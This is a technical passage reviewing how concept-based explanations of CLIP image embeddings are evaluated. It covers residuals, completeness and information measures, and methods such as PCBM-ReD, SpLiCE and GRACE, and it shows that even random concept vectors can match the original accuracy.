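Results for CLIP suggest that discarding a large residual can leave accuracy mostly intact. SpLiCE, as noted earlier, classifies images well despite its large residual. *SCoCCA* concludes instead that "reconstruction quality directly translates to preserved discriminative performance". Its method had the highest reconstruction similarity of those compared, a cosine of 0.76, and was about as accurate as CLIP. But at that similarity, the reconstruction misses at least 42% of the embedding's squared length. Because the method performed well despite a residual this large, the result is weak evidence that closer reconstructions are what preserve accuracy.

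### Accuracy and completeness

A more direct measure is the drop in accuracy when x̂ replaces x. It should always come with a statement of whether the head was frozen or retrained, since the first case above gives 0% for one and 100% for the other. (Here the original head's own predictions serve as the correct labels.)

The drop in accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose that among 100 images, removing the residual makes ten correct predictions wrong and ten wrong predictions correct. Accuracy stays the same, but a fifth of the predictions have changed. Counting how often the model makes the same prediction with and without the residual would reveal this.

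Yeh and colleagues turn accuracy into a completeness score. Let s be the concept scores for one input, h the original head, y the correct label and a the accuracy of random guessing. Then

η = (sup_g P[y = argmax h(g(s))] − a) / (P[y = argmax h(x)] − a)

The denominator is how much more accurate the original model is than guessing. For the numerator, a function g turns the concept scores back into an embedding, and the original head makes a prediction from it. The symbol "sup" means that g should be the best possible function. In practice, g is a small trained neural network with 500 hidden units. A score of 1 means that the concepts support the same accuracy as the full embedding, and 0 means that they are no better than guessing.

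In one test, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97 for a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Guessing would be right half the time, so the concepts alone gave an accuracy of about 88.8%.

Yeh and colleagues freeze the head h in this formula partly so that the score reflects the model they are explaining. But a linear head may constrain the score very little, so the score behaves more like a test with a retrained head. If the class weight vectors are linearly independent, any set of logits can be produced by some embedding, and a flexible enough g can learn to output that embedding. The score then depends only on how well the labels can be predicted from the concept scores. It could even exceed 1, because g learns from the true labels and might correct some of the original model's mistakes.

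Completeness can rise unevenly as concepts are added. Yeh and colleagues give an example with m independent concepts, each present half the time, where the model's output depends on whether the number present is odd or even. All m concepts together have a completeness of 1, but if one is left out, the others don't help predict the output and completeness drops to 0.

For a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction, no training is necessary. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that the main term of the score, the best accuracy at recovering the model's prediction from the concept, is

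½ + ½ Σ |average prediction when c = ℓ| × P(c = ℓ)

where the sum covers both values ℓ of the concept c, and predictions count as +1 or −1. Suppose 40% of images are striped, and the model predicts "zebra" for 90% of those and for 5% of the rest. The average predictions are 0.8 and −0.9, and the formula gives ½ + ½(0.8 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.93. In other words, someone told only whether each image is striped could guess the model's answer 93% of the time.

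Vielhaben and colleagues define completeness from the head's weights instead of its accuracy. For one class,

η = 1 − |u⊥|² / |u|²

where u⊥ is the part of the class's weight vector perpendicular to all the concepts. Applied to the difference vectors in the example, the formula gives 0.06 for zebra against tiger and 1 for zebra against snake. This needs no labels or training, and it shows how much of the head lies outside the concepts.

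However, the formula for η doesn't include the embeddings. If the third number were the same in every image, removing it would only shift the margin by a constant, which adjusting b would correct, yet η would still be 0.06. A high η can also be misleading. A head with weights (1, 0, 0.1) has an η of 0.99, but if an embedding's third number were 50, removing it would lower the logit by 5.

*CBM-Bench* (2026), a test suite for CBMs, uses the word "completeness" in yet another sense. It ranks concepts by how much masking each one is expected to change the correct class's logit. It then removes them in that order and plots the fall in performance, or starts with every concept masked and restores them one by one. A model does well if a few concepts supply most of the evidence. The test works entirely inside the bottleneck, so it can't detect anything that the concepts failed to capture.

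Bhalla and colleagues ran a test of this type on their face photographs. They set the scores for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero and classified the images again without retraining. Accuracy for glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy for gender fell by only one percentage point.

### Information about the label

Accuracy measures only whether the top class is right. Mutual information is a finer measure. It is defined as I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), where the entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y in bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once the embedding X is known.

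The concept scores S are computed from X, so they can't contain information about the label that X lacks. This is the data-processing inequality:

I(Y; S) ≤ I(Y; X)

The difference between the two sides is the information lost, I(Y; X | S). This is the information that the embedding X contains about the label Y beyond what the scores S provide. No head, however flexible, can recover it from the scores alone.

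Information can be lost without any drop in accuracy. For example, a scan might show that half of patients have a 60% risk of a disease and the other half have a 90% risk. If the concept scores don't distinguish the two groups, the predicted risk is 75% for every patient. The best guess is "disease" for every patient with or without the distinction, and it is right 75% of the time. But the scores have lost 0.09 bits of information per patient, which could matter to a doctor deciding whom to treat first.

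In theoretical work, the condition often concerns the true concept labels C instead of the model's scores. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines a concept set as complete if I(Y; X | C) is close to zero, where X is the input. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real datasets rarely meet this condition, because labeling concepts is expensive and it is hard to know in advance which ones a task will need.

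A model's scores may also contain more than the true labels do. This excess is leakage, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines it as

I(Y; S | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | S, C)

Leakage can compensate for an incomplete concept set, so high accuracy from the scores doesn't prove that the named concepts are complete. Espinosa Zarlenga illustrates how much can lie outside the named concepts with a bird classifier that has only 22 of them. Its accuracy was 47.6% with little leakage and 73.3% when it could also use 500 unnamed numbers.

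The main weakness of these measures is that researchers can only estimate the information in embeddings, because embeddings are continuous and have many dimensions. Researchers commonly train one classifier on X and another on S, then compare their average prediction losses. Each loss overestimates the true remaining uncertainty by an unknown amount, so the difference can be too high or too low.

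### One example under every measure

The two cases from the discussion of retraining allow a direct comparison of the measures. Suppose p, q and r are normally distributed with mean zero. The standard deviation is 1 for p and q, which vary independently of each other, and 0.5 for r. The correct label is whatever the original zebra–tiger head predicts from the full embedding.

| Measure | r is always half of p | r is independent of p and q |
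|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance | 11% | 11% |
| Completeness from the head's weights | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Accuracy with a frozen head | 0% | 65% |
| Accuracy with a retrained head | 100% | 65% |
| Completeness from accuracy | 1 | 0.30 |
| Label information lost | 0 of 1 bit | 0.90 of 1 bit |

The first two measures are the same in both cases because neither depends on how the residual relates to the concepts. The last three show no loss in the first case, although the frozen head gets every image wrong. The frozen head is the relevant test for explaining an existing model, while the retrained head matters more for building a new model on the concepts.

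### When information adds up

The logit split is an exact sum, so it is tempting to divide information the same way and say, for instance, that the concepts hold 70% of the label information and the residual holds 30%. This is usually wrong. Let A be the concept part of the embedding and B the residual part. The information in both is always

I(Y; A, B) = I(Y; A) + I(Y; B | A)

The second term is what the residual adds for someone who already knows the concepts. It equals I(Y; B), the information in the residual alone, only if

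I(A; B | Y) = I(A; B)

This means that learning the label must not change the strength of the statistical link between A and B. The condition fails if A and B both reveal the same yes-or-no label, because each holds one bit of information about the label but together they still hold only one. It can also fail when A and B are independent. If they are independent coin flips and the label is whether they match, neither alone holds any information about the label, but together they hold one bit.

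Perpendicular vectors don't guarantee independence either. In the first case above, the residual is perpendicular to both concept vectors, but the concept scores determine it completely.

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides a language model's internal vectors into a concept subspace and everything perpendicular to it, and examines how much information each part holds about a concept, such as whether the next verb is singular or plural. The paper describes an imaginary language in which "walk" appears only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The choice of verb then reveals its grammatical number, so the perpendicular part still holds all 0.88 bits of information about number after the correct number direction has been removed. Reducing this to zero would also require deleting the verb's identity.

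They solve this by calculating the information as if the two parts were independent, combining the concept part of one vector with the perpendicular part of another. They then prove that the information splits additively under two further conditions: the perpendicular part must hold almost no information about the concept (erasure), and the concept subspace must hold almost all of it (encapsulation). One of the two terms is then nearly zero, so the result has little bearing on cases where both parts hold substantial information.

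Guerner and colleagues tested GPT-2 and Llama 2 on grammar and on opinions in restaurant reviews, using an established method to find each concept subspace. Neither model fully met either condition. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average was 0.64 for erasure and 0.50 for encapsulation. The information in the two parts summed to between 25% and 121% of the original total, depending on the concept. A safer description of a residual gives the information in the concepts and the extra information the residual adds to them, because these two amounts always sum to the total.

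### Complete concepts with the wrong values

The prediction measures above all test whether the concepts are enough for the task. A concept set can pass even when the model's scores for those concepts are badly wrong. Han and Kim (2026), in *Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode*, found a clear example in ultrasound videos of the heart.

Their model estimates the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Doctors calculate it from the ventricle's volume when it is fullest (end-diastolic) and emptiest (end-systolic):

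ejection fraction = 100 × (fullest − emptiest) / fullest

Han and Kim used these two volumes as the concepts. The model had no residual path, so it predicted from the volumes alone. The two volumes are a complete set of concepts for this task because they determine the ejection fraction exactly.

But many pairs of volumes give the same ejection fraction. For example, 100 and 40 mL give 60%, and so do 2 and 0.8 mL. Training that only rewards the correct ratio doesn't favor the first pair. Han and Kim state the general rule that if a change to the concepts never affects the output, training on the output can't distinguish the original concepts from the changed ones.

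The training set was 7,460 videos from EchoNet-Dynamic, a public dataset, and the test set was 1,276 others. The encoder divided each clip into 16 time steps, and a small network estimated a volume for each step. The largest and smallest estimates were the two concepts. One version learned from the ejection fraction alone, another also learned from the true volumes in milliliters, and a third predicted the ejection fraction directly, without concepts. All three started from the same trained encoder.

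| | Ejection fraction only | With volumes in mL |
|---|---|---|
| Error in ejection fraction (percentage points) | 6.89 | 7.30 |
| Error in fullest volume | 89.8 mL | 25.8 mL |
| Error in emptiest volume | 43.0 mL | 16.0 mL |
| Spread of fullest volumes (true: 45.7 mL) | 0.1 mL | 22.5 mL |
| Spread of emptiest volumes (true: 35.7 mL) | 0.1 mL | 19.6 mL |

The error is the average absolute error, and the spread is the standard deviation. Direct prediction had an error of 7.13 points, so the concept layer didn't hurt accuracy. But the version trained on the ejection fraction alone estimated that every ventricle held between 1.6 and 2.0 mL at its fullest, when the true average was 91.6 mL. If a doctor corrected the fullest volume to 100 mL and left the emptiest volume at 0.8 mL, the model would calculate an ejection fraction of 99%.

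Checking the concepts by correlation alone would miss this failure, because the estimates of the heart's volume at its emptiest had a correlation of 0.63 with the true values without volume training and 0.66 with it. The error in milliliters shows it clearly. Han and Kim first tried to fix the problem by training the model to match the correct ratio between the volumes, but this added nothing because it is the same objective as matching the ejection fraction.

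A residual path wouldn't help here, since the task needs no information beyond the two volumes. The model lacked training on a quantity that depends on absolute size. Adding that training raised the error in ejection fraction by 0.4 points. This is more than the 0.13-point difference between two repeated runs, but the confidence intervals for the models with and without it overlap.

The absolute accuracy is modest too. Always guessing the same ejection fraction would give an error of 9.1 points, and an established video model had an error of 4.8. The data came from one institution. Even with volume training, the estimates varied only about half as much as the true volumes. Han and Kim suspect that resizing every video to the same dimensions removes information about the heart's real size, but they haven't confirmed this.

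## Concept models that discard the residual

Gong and colleagues tested PCBM-ReD (post-hoc concept bottleneck model via representation decomposition), a CLIP-based model that discards the residual and predicts from the reconstruction, on 11 image datasets. Its average accuracy was 86.97%, compared with 87.38% for an ordinary linear head. This small gap is weak evidence that the residual hardly matters, because the method's settings call for at least 650 concepts per image in a space of 768 dimensions, which leaves little residual to discard. SpLiCE and a newer method, GRACE, use far fewer concepts and lose much more accuracy.

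### Finding and naming candidate concepts

PCBM-ReD first trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the CLIP embeddings of a dataset's training images. The main experiments use the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, whose embeddings have 768 entries according to Radford and colleagues. The SAE has four times as many directions, or 3,072.

For each direction, Gong and colleagues take the 20 images that activate it most strongly. Llama 3.2, which processes both images and text, identifies what each image shows and then describes its appearance without naming the class. From the 20 descriptions, the language model DeepSeek-V3 generates ten short phrases for their common features. It then rates each phrase from 1 to 10, with high ratings for features that are visible, distinguish the classes and don't rely on shortcuts such as the background. In one bird example, "white bellies" scored 8 and "aquatic environment"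 scored 3. Only phrases that score above 6 stay in the pool.

The SAE is not used after this. The concept vectors are CLIP's text embeddings of the phrases, not the directions the SAE learned from images. The two can differ a lot, as Lee and colleagues found when they compared image and text directions for everyday objects. So even if the SAE reconstructs the embeddings almost perfectly, the resulting concept set could still leave a large residual.

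### Choosing the concept set

The pool contains many overlapping phrases, so PCBM-ReD selects a subset. It looks for the concepts that minimize the total squared residual over a sample of training images:

Σᵢ min |xᵢ − (β₁c₁ + β₂c₂ + … + βₘcₘ)|²

The minimum is over the weights β, which can differ for each image xᵢ. Trying every subset would take too long, so the method adds one concept at a time, always the one that reduces the total the most.

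Recomputing all the weights for every candidate would also be slow, and Gong and colleagues derive a shortcut. Let r be the part of a candidate vector that is perpendicular to all the concepts chosen so far. Their update formula simplifies to a reduction in the total of

Σᵢ (xᵢ·r)² / |r|²

Only the new part of a candidate can therefore reduce the residual. In the running example, the image is x = (2, 1.5, 1), and "four-legged" alone leaves a squared residual of 1.49. The new part of "striped" is r = (0.64, −0.48, 0), so adding it reduces the squared residual by 0.56²/0.64 = 0.49, to 1. If r is zero, the candidate is a weighted sum of concepts already in the set, and the method drops it. The chosen concepts are always linearly independent, so there can be at most 768 of them.

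The first step of the printed algorithm mistakenly picks the concept that leaves the largest residual (argmax) instead of the smallest (argmin). In the example, "striped" alone leaves 3.25 and "four-legged" leaves 1.49, so the printed rule would start with "striped". The same line appears in the version Gong and colleagues published at AAAI 2026. It is probably a misprint, because every later step uses argmin. Even if the experiments followed the printed rule, the error would have wasted only about one place in the concept set.

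The formula for the projection matrix contains a second slip. The paper stores concepts as rows, but the printed formula works only if they are columns. The appendix starts its derivation from the correct form.

### From an image to a prediction

Once the concept set is fixed, PCBM-ReD decomposes each image with orthogonal matching pursuit, an algorithm from 1993. It works as follows:

1. Start with the whole embedding as the residual.
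2. Find the concept vector with the largest dot product with the residual, ignoring the sign, and add it to the explanation.
3. Recalculate the weights of all the concepts in the explanation by least squares, and update the residual.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the explanation has the allowed number of concepts.

For x = (2, 1.5, 1), the dot products are 2 for "striped" and 2.4 for "four-legged", so the algorithm picks "four-legged" with a weight of 2.4. The residual is then (0.56, −0.42, 1), which has a dot product of 0.56 with "striped" and 0 with "four-legged". The algorithm adds "striped", and least squares sets the weights to 0.875 for "striped" and 1.875 for "four-legged". The method is called "orthogonal" because step 3 always leaves a residual perpendicular to every concept chosen so far.

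*Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement* (2025) describes a link between this algorithm and information pursuit, a method that selects a series of questions about an input, each the most informative given the answers so far. Calculating how informative each question would be takes a lot of computation, but under certain assumptions the calculation reduces to a linear projection like the one in matching pursuit.

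PCBM-ReD then discards the residual and trains a linear head on the reconstruction x̂. If W holds the head's weights for all the classes and b its constants, the class totals are

Wᵀx̂ + b = w₁(Wᵀc₁) + w₂(Wᵀc₂) + … + wₘ(Wᵀcₘ) + b

Without the residual's term, the logit split from the previous section depends on the image only through the concept scores. A model that computes its logits this way is a concept bottleneck model (CBM).

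### Accuracy on 11 datasets

Gong and colleagues report two kinds of test. In the first, they train a head on labeled images. In the second, zero-shot classification, they use CLIP's fixed text classifier from the previous section. The table shows accuracy in percent for the first test. Its last column shows the change in zero-shot accuracy, in percentage points, when reconstructions replace the original embeddings.

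| Dataset | Linear head | PCBM-ReD | Difference | Zero-shot change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.90 | 84.48 | +0.58 | −0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.10 | 98.05 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.48 | 87.27 | −0.21 | −0.04 |
| Food-101 | 93.17 | 93.16 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Aircraft models | 64.03 | 62.95 | −1.08 | +0.24 |
| Flower species | 99.45 | 99.39 | −0.06 | +0.12 |
| CUB (birds) | 84.54 | 84.80 | +0.26 | −0.16 |
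| UCF-101 (actions) | 90.67 | 90.38 | −0.29 | +0.05 |
| DTD (textures) | 81.68 | 81.44 | −0.24 | 0.00 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 83.18 | 81.39 | −1.79 | +0.30 |
| RESISC45 (satellite images) | 94.98 | 93.31 | −1.67 | 0.00 |
| Average | 87.38 | 86.97 | −0.41 | +0.04 |

Aircraft, skin lesions and satellite images account for almost the entire gap in the first test, while the differences on the other eight datasets nearly cancel out. The result for skin lesions is uncertain, because the test set has only 1,005 images and the difference is 18 images. The satellite test has 25,200 images, so its difference of about 420 is unlikely to be due to chance. Gong and colleagues suggest that general-purpose language models struggle to describe skin tumors in the right terms.

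PCBM-ReD was also more accurate than earlier CBMs. LaBo, a 2023 model whose concepts come from a language model, averaged 85.72% on the same datasets. On three datasets with a smaller version of CLIP, PCBM-ReD averaged 76.88%, compared with 77.01% for a linear head and 75.45% for the next-best CBM.

### What the small gap measures

PCBM-ReD aims to explain each image with "only a few key concepts", but in its appendix the search for the number of active concepts runs from 650 up to the full set. With 650 independent concept vectors in use, the residual can lie in at most 118 of the 768 dimensions. It is probably smaller than this suggests, because both the selection and the matching pursuit favor concepts that account for much of the embedding.

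If all 768 independent concepts are active, the reconstruction equals the embedding and there is no residual. The "concept bottleneck" is then an ordinary linear classifier written in different coordinates. It could match the original accuracy with any concept names, or even with random concept vectors.

The linear head also differs from PCBM-ReD in the features it receives. Gong and colleagues took the linear head's accuracy from an earlier paper, which used CLIP's image features before their projection into the space shared with text. For ViT-L/14, these features have 1,024 entries, according to both Radford and colleagues and *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (2025). PCBM-ReD receives only the projected features, which have 768 entries and have lost some information, so some of the 0.41-point gap may come from the projection rather than from discarding the residual.

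Differences in training could also work in the other direction and hide part of the loss, since PCBM-ReD's head starts from the text embeddings of the class names, which may help it. On ImageNet, PCBM-ReD did better than the linear head. A difference in training seems a more likely explanation than reduced overfitting, which removing information can cause, because there are 1.28 million training images. Training the same head in the same way on the full 768-entry embeddings would show how much the residual contributes.

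The zero-shot test avoids both problems because it uses the same space and the same fixed classifier for the embeddings and the reconstructions. Accuracy barely changed on any dataset. But this test is lenient in another way, because its class vectors and the concept vectors are both text embeddings. Matching pursuit leaves a residual perpendicular to every active concept vector. If a class vector is close to a weighted sum of the active concept vectors, even a large residual has almost no effect on that class's score. A head trained on images can also use directions that text vectors don't cover. This might be why accuracy on satellite images fell with a trained head but not in the zero-shot test, although the linear head's extra features could also explain it.

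Gong and colleagues provide better evidence by varying the size of the concept set. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB rose with more concepts and nearly leveled off at 300, though 50 already gave reasonable results. These models must have used fewer than 650 concepts per image. A set of 300 leaves at least 468 dimensions uncovered, so the residual could be substantial, but a retrained head seems to need little from it on these datasets. The experiment did not include any of the three datasets with the largest losses.

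Their concept selection method also beat random selection and a clustering method, especially for small sets. A smaller advantage for larger sets is expected, because any large enough set of independent vectors spans most of the space.

In another comparison, scores from the decomposition gave much higher accuracy than CLIP's image–text similarities. If every concept is active and the concepts are linearly independent, the least-squares weights are a reversible linear transformation of the dot products. Both kinds of score then contain the same information, and a linear head could in principle do equally well with either. The advantage probably comes from how easily the head learns from each.

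Each class total is the sum of contributions from at least 650 active concepts, but the explanations list only the top three. For a Tibetan terrier, these were "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes", "an animal with a black-tipped tail" and "a black dog with a short snout". The black-tipped tail was also the top concept for a rooster. When Gong and colleagues asked 39 volunteers to rate such explanations, PCBM-ReD scored higher than LaBo overall but lower for food. But the volunteers saw only correct predictions, and their ratings don't measure how much of each prediction the three concepts account for. Matching pursuit also allows negative weights, so large contributions from similar phrases can cancel, as "striped" and "stripy" did in an earlier example.

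### SpLiCE and its penalty on weights

SpLiCE, the 2024 method of Bhalla and colleagues, aims for explanations that a person could read in full. After subtracting the average image and rescaling the embedding to length 1, it finds the weights that minimize

|w₁c₁ + … + wₘcₘ − x|² + 2λ(w₁ + … + wₘ), with every w ≥ 0

The second term penalizes the total weight, with strength λ. At the best solution, every concept vector's dot product with the residual is at most λ, and it is exactly λ for concepts with nonzero weight. A concept therefore enters the explanation only if its dot product with the residual would otherwise exceed λ. Values of λ of about 0.2 to 0.3 gave 5 to 20 concepts per image on most datasets.

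The penalty also shrinks the remaining weights. In the running example, λ = 1.4 is just enough to remove "striped" and leaves "four-legged" with a weight of 1.0, while matching pursuit with one concept gives it 2.4. SpLiCE rescales its reconstruction afterwards, which corrects the overall length but not the balance between concepts.

It also adds the average image back, which makes reconstruction quality harder to measure. Bhalla and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of about 0.3 between pairs of images. This implies that the average image, without any concepts, has a cosine similarity of about 0.55 with a typical embedding. Any similarity measured after the average is added back should be compared with 0.55, not zero.

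Rocchi and colleagues describe SpLiCE as primarily a method for interpreting CLIP, not a classifier. Bhalla and colleagues also propose using its reconstructions in place of the original embeddings, and tested this with zero-shot classification. The numbers are accuracies in percent:

| Dataset | Concepts per image | CLIP | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 20–35 | 90 | 86 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 20–35 | 67 | 66 |
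| STL10 | 20–35 | 96 | 96 |
| VOC 2007 | 20–35 | 92 | 83 |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 | 75.0 | 76.8 |
| MIT States | 512 | 46.9 | 47.4 |
| ImageNet | 512 | 55.2 | 55.2 |

SpLiCE loses no accuracy with 512 concepts, which equals the number of dimensions in its version of CLIP. PCBM-ReD has a similar result with at least 650 concepts in 768 dimensions. With 20 to 35 concepts, the accuracy loss ranges from zero to nine points.

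Trained heads appear to need even fewer concepts. On CIFAR-100, a head trained on SpLiCE's representation scored 95% with an average of three concepts per image, compared with 97% for the full embeddings. But these are probably not ordinary 100-class accuracies, because Gong and colleagues' linear head reached only 87.5% with a larger CLIP model. The scores may come from a more lenient measure, which would hide much of the accuracy lost by using few concepts.

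Without a residual path, the head receives only the concept scores, so removing a concept's score removes all information about that concept except what remains in the scores of correlated concepts. Bhalla and colleagues applied this to a dataset where waterbirds usually appear over water, so a trained head often misclassifies waterbirds on land. Removing concepts such as "forest" and "bamboo" raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 48% to 60%, while accuracy for landbirds on land fell only from 98% to 97%.

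### GRACE and the similarities between images

*A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) argues that close reconstruction is the wrong goal because text vectors can't fully rebuild image embeddings. Its method, GRACE, tries to preserve the similarities between images instead.

GRACE first computes the cosine similarity between an image and every concept in its vocabulary. A small network multiplies each similarity by a factor between 0 and 1, which reduces the influence of synonyms. A softmax function then turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1. The reconstruction is

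x̂ = Q(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₘcₘ)

where Q is a learned rotation, possibly with a reflection, that is the same for every image. It moves the text vectors closer to the image embeddings without changing the angles between concepts.

One part of the training objective compares every pair of images in a batch:

Σ (cos(x̂ᵢ, x̂ⱼ) − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ))²

The first part stays the same if all the reconstructions rotate together, so it could be zero even with a large residual. The second part trains each reconstruction to be closer to its own embedding than to those of other images, but this doesn't require the reconstruction to be very close to its embedding either. Two further terms favor explanations with a few large weights and similar weights for images of the same category.

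The rotation involves a compromise, which Peirone and colleagues tested on video. They measured how well the reconstructions preserved the original model's predictions (faithfulness) and how well similarities between the concept weights matched human judgments of similarity:

| Transformation of concept vectors | Faithfulness | Correlation with human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 53.9 |
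| Rotation (GRACE) | 77.9 | 51.0 |
| Any linear transformation | 79.9 | 48.3 |
| Small neural network | 80.4 | 47.9 |

Transforming the concept vectors more freely made the reconstructions more faithful but made the weights match human judgments less closely. With a larger vocabulary of 2,139 concepts, GRACE's correlation with human judgments rose to 56.3, higher than the 51.7 that the original video model achieved by comparing videos with captions. The concept weights can therefore be useful for comparing videos even when the reconstructions lose accuracy on other tasks.

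On ImageNet, zero-shot accuracy fell from 61.9% with CLIP's embeddings to 48.0% with GRACE's reconstructions and 42.9% with SpLiCE's. Faithfulness was 60% for GRACE and 51% for SpLiCE. GRACE's result is not entirely zero-shot, because its training used ImageNet's class labels to decide which images should have similar weights. When Peirone and colleagues trained GRACE on some ImageNet classes and tested it on others, its accuracy stayed close to that of a version trained on all the classes.

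Accuracy fell more on other datasets, from 80.9% to 62.7% on Food-101 and from 63.4% to 32.1% on flower species. Peirone and colleagues note that some concepts may be missing from the vocabulary or hard to put into words, and suggest modeling the remaining information in future work.

### Accuracy with fewer concepts

| | PCBM-ReD | SpLiCE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Small residual | Small residual and small total weight | Preserve similarities between images |
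| Concept weights | Positive or negative | Zero or positive | Positive, sum to 1 |
| Concepts per image | At least 650 | Usually 5–20 | All, but most have little weight |
| ImageNet, original embeddings | 72.9% | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| ImageNet, reconstructions | 72.9% | 42.9% | 48.0% |

The accuracies are zero-shot, and those for SpLiCE come from Peirone and colleagues. PCBM-ReD used a larger CLIP model, so only the drops in accuracy are comparable, and they also reflect differences in vocabulary and training. Still, the pattern fits SpLiCE's own results, where 512 concepts preserved accuracy but 20 to 35 often did not.

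The number of concepts per image can be hard to define. GRACE's softmax, for example, gives every concept a nonzero weight. On video, with the 2,139-concept vocabulary, the top 50 concepts had 73% of the total weight, and the rest was spread over more than 2,000 others. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) counts a concept as active if its score is above 0.01, and by that count its model used a mean of 490 concepts per image and a median of 190. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) limits the number by searching a bank of millions of concepts for those most similar to the image, then choosing among them with sparse regression.

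How much accuracy is lost by using few concepts depends on the task. GRACE's accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 81.4% when the task was to choose which of five clips from different videos matched a description. It fell by about half on separating 102 flower species, which requires finer detail.

The loss in accuracy also depends on whether the vocabulary includes the class names. STL10 has ten classes with everyday names such as "dog" and "truck", so a single word can be enough to classify a picture, and SpLiCE lost no accuracy there. The VOC classes also have common names, but SpLiCE lost nine points on them, possibly because many of the photographs show several objects. Adding class names can make a short explanation more accurate but less informative. In *SCoCCA*, the concepts for ImageNet are the class names, such as "An image of a beagle". If a model classifies a dog as a beagle because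 the "beagle" concept is active, we still don't know which features of the picture led to that answer.

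## Why a small residual or high accuracy does not show that the concepts are meaningful

Any d linearly independent vectors can exactly reconstruct every d-dimensional embedding, so a concept set can leave no residual and match the original model's accuracy even if all its names are wrong. For example, the arbitrary directions (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) could be named "velvet", "jazz" and "Tuesday". Their dot products with the embedding from earlier sections, x = (2, 1.5, 1), are 3.5, 2.5 and 3. These scores determine x completely. Its first entry, for instance, is (3.5 − 2.5 + 3)/2 = 2.

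A head can also use the scores to reproduce the original predictions. The zebra–tiger comparison had a margin of −1 for this image, which means tiger. With weights of 1.25, −1.25 and −0.75 on the three scores, the margin is

1.25 × 3.5 − 1.25 × 2.5 − 0.75 × 3 = −1

The same weights also give the original margin for every other image. But in the new explanation, "velvet" is the evidence for zebra and "jazz" is the main evidence for tiger.

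PCBM-ReD comes close to this situation, so its small loss of accuracy is not evidence that its concept names are accurate.

### Accuracy with random concepts

Many concept sets have fewer vectors than the embedding has dimensions. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, calculated how well random vectors do in that case. Suppose the original head multiplies the embedding by weights w, and a new linear head sees only the embedding's dot products with k random vectors. If the new head is as good as possible, its expected squared error in reproducing the original output is at most

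λ(1 − k/d)|w|² if k is less than d, and 0 otherwise

Here λ is the variance of the embeddings in the direction where they vary most. The bound falls linearly as k grows, so using half as many random vectors as dimensions halves it. The actual error is usually smaller because the bound uses λ as the variance in every direction, while the variance in most directions is much lower.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, prove that far fewer than d random vectors can be enough. Their proof rests on three assumptions:

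- All embeddings lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions. Each one can then be written as x = Uz, where z is a list of m coordinates and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors.
- The original head is linear, apart from a final softmax that turns class totals into probabilities.
- The concept scores are s = σ(Px), where P is a random matrix with K rows, K is at least m, and σ is a function that one can undo, such as tanh.

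The scores then determine the embedding:

x = U(PU)†σ⁻¹(s)

The first step, reading from right to left, undoes σ and gives Px = PUz. The K × m matrix PU has linearly independent columns with probability 1 because P is random, so its pseudoinverse, written †, recovers z exactly, and U turns z back into x. A head that carries out these steps and then applies the original head makes the original prediction on every image. If the scores are plain dot products, without σ, all the steps are linear, and an ordinary linear head can reproduce the original predictions.

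The example shows why fewer vectors suffice. If the third number is always half the first, as in one of the earlier cases, the embeddings lie on a plane, and "velvet" and "jazz" are enough to recover all three numbers. The first is 2 × (3.5 − 2.5) = 2, the second is 2 × 2.5 − 3.5 = 1.5, and the third is half the first, or 1.

Real embeddings don't lie exactly in a small flat subspace, but many researchers believe they lie near a curved surface with few dimensions. For that case, Schmalwasser and colleagues use an existing theorem about random projections. The number of projections needed to roughly preserve the distances between embeddings grows in proportion to the surface's dimension, m, but only with the logarithm of the embedding's dimension, d. Recovering the embedding may require a nonlinear head. The proof shows that a suitable head exists, but not that training will find it.

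Their experiments suggest that training finds something similar. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, they used a version of CLIP as the encoder, drew K random unit vectors as "concepts", and trained only a linear head on the resulting scores. Accuracy rose with K and approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. A separate linear decoder reconstructed the embeddings with less error as K grew.

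They then built post-hoc CBMs with real concepts, taken from a labeled image collection called Broden, from the knowledge graph ConceptNet or from GPT-3. At the same K, these models were only marginally more accurate than models built with random vectors. The results for CIFAR-10, CUB and a synthetic dataset were similar. The named concepts may still be meaningful, but the models' accuracy is little evidence that they are.

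*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites a precedent for this finding, a 2023 experiment in which concept models reached similar accuracy with random words in place of concepts.

### Heads that compensate for wrong concepts

One has to test concepts directly to find out whether they are meaningful. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a set of concept detectors faithful if it predicts the true concept labels as well as possible on the images the model will classify. They tested this on Elements, a synthetic dataset of geometric objects, each with a shape, a color and a texture, such as a red striped square. Because the images are synthetic, every true concept label is available.

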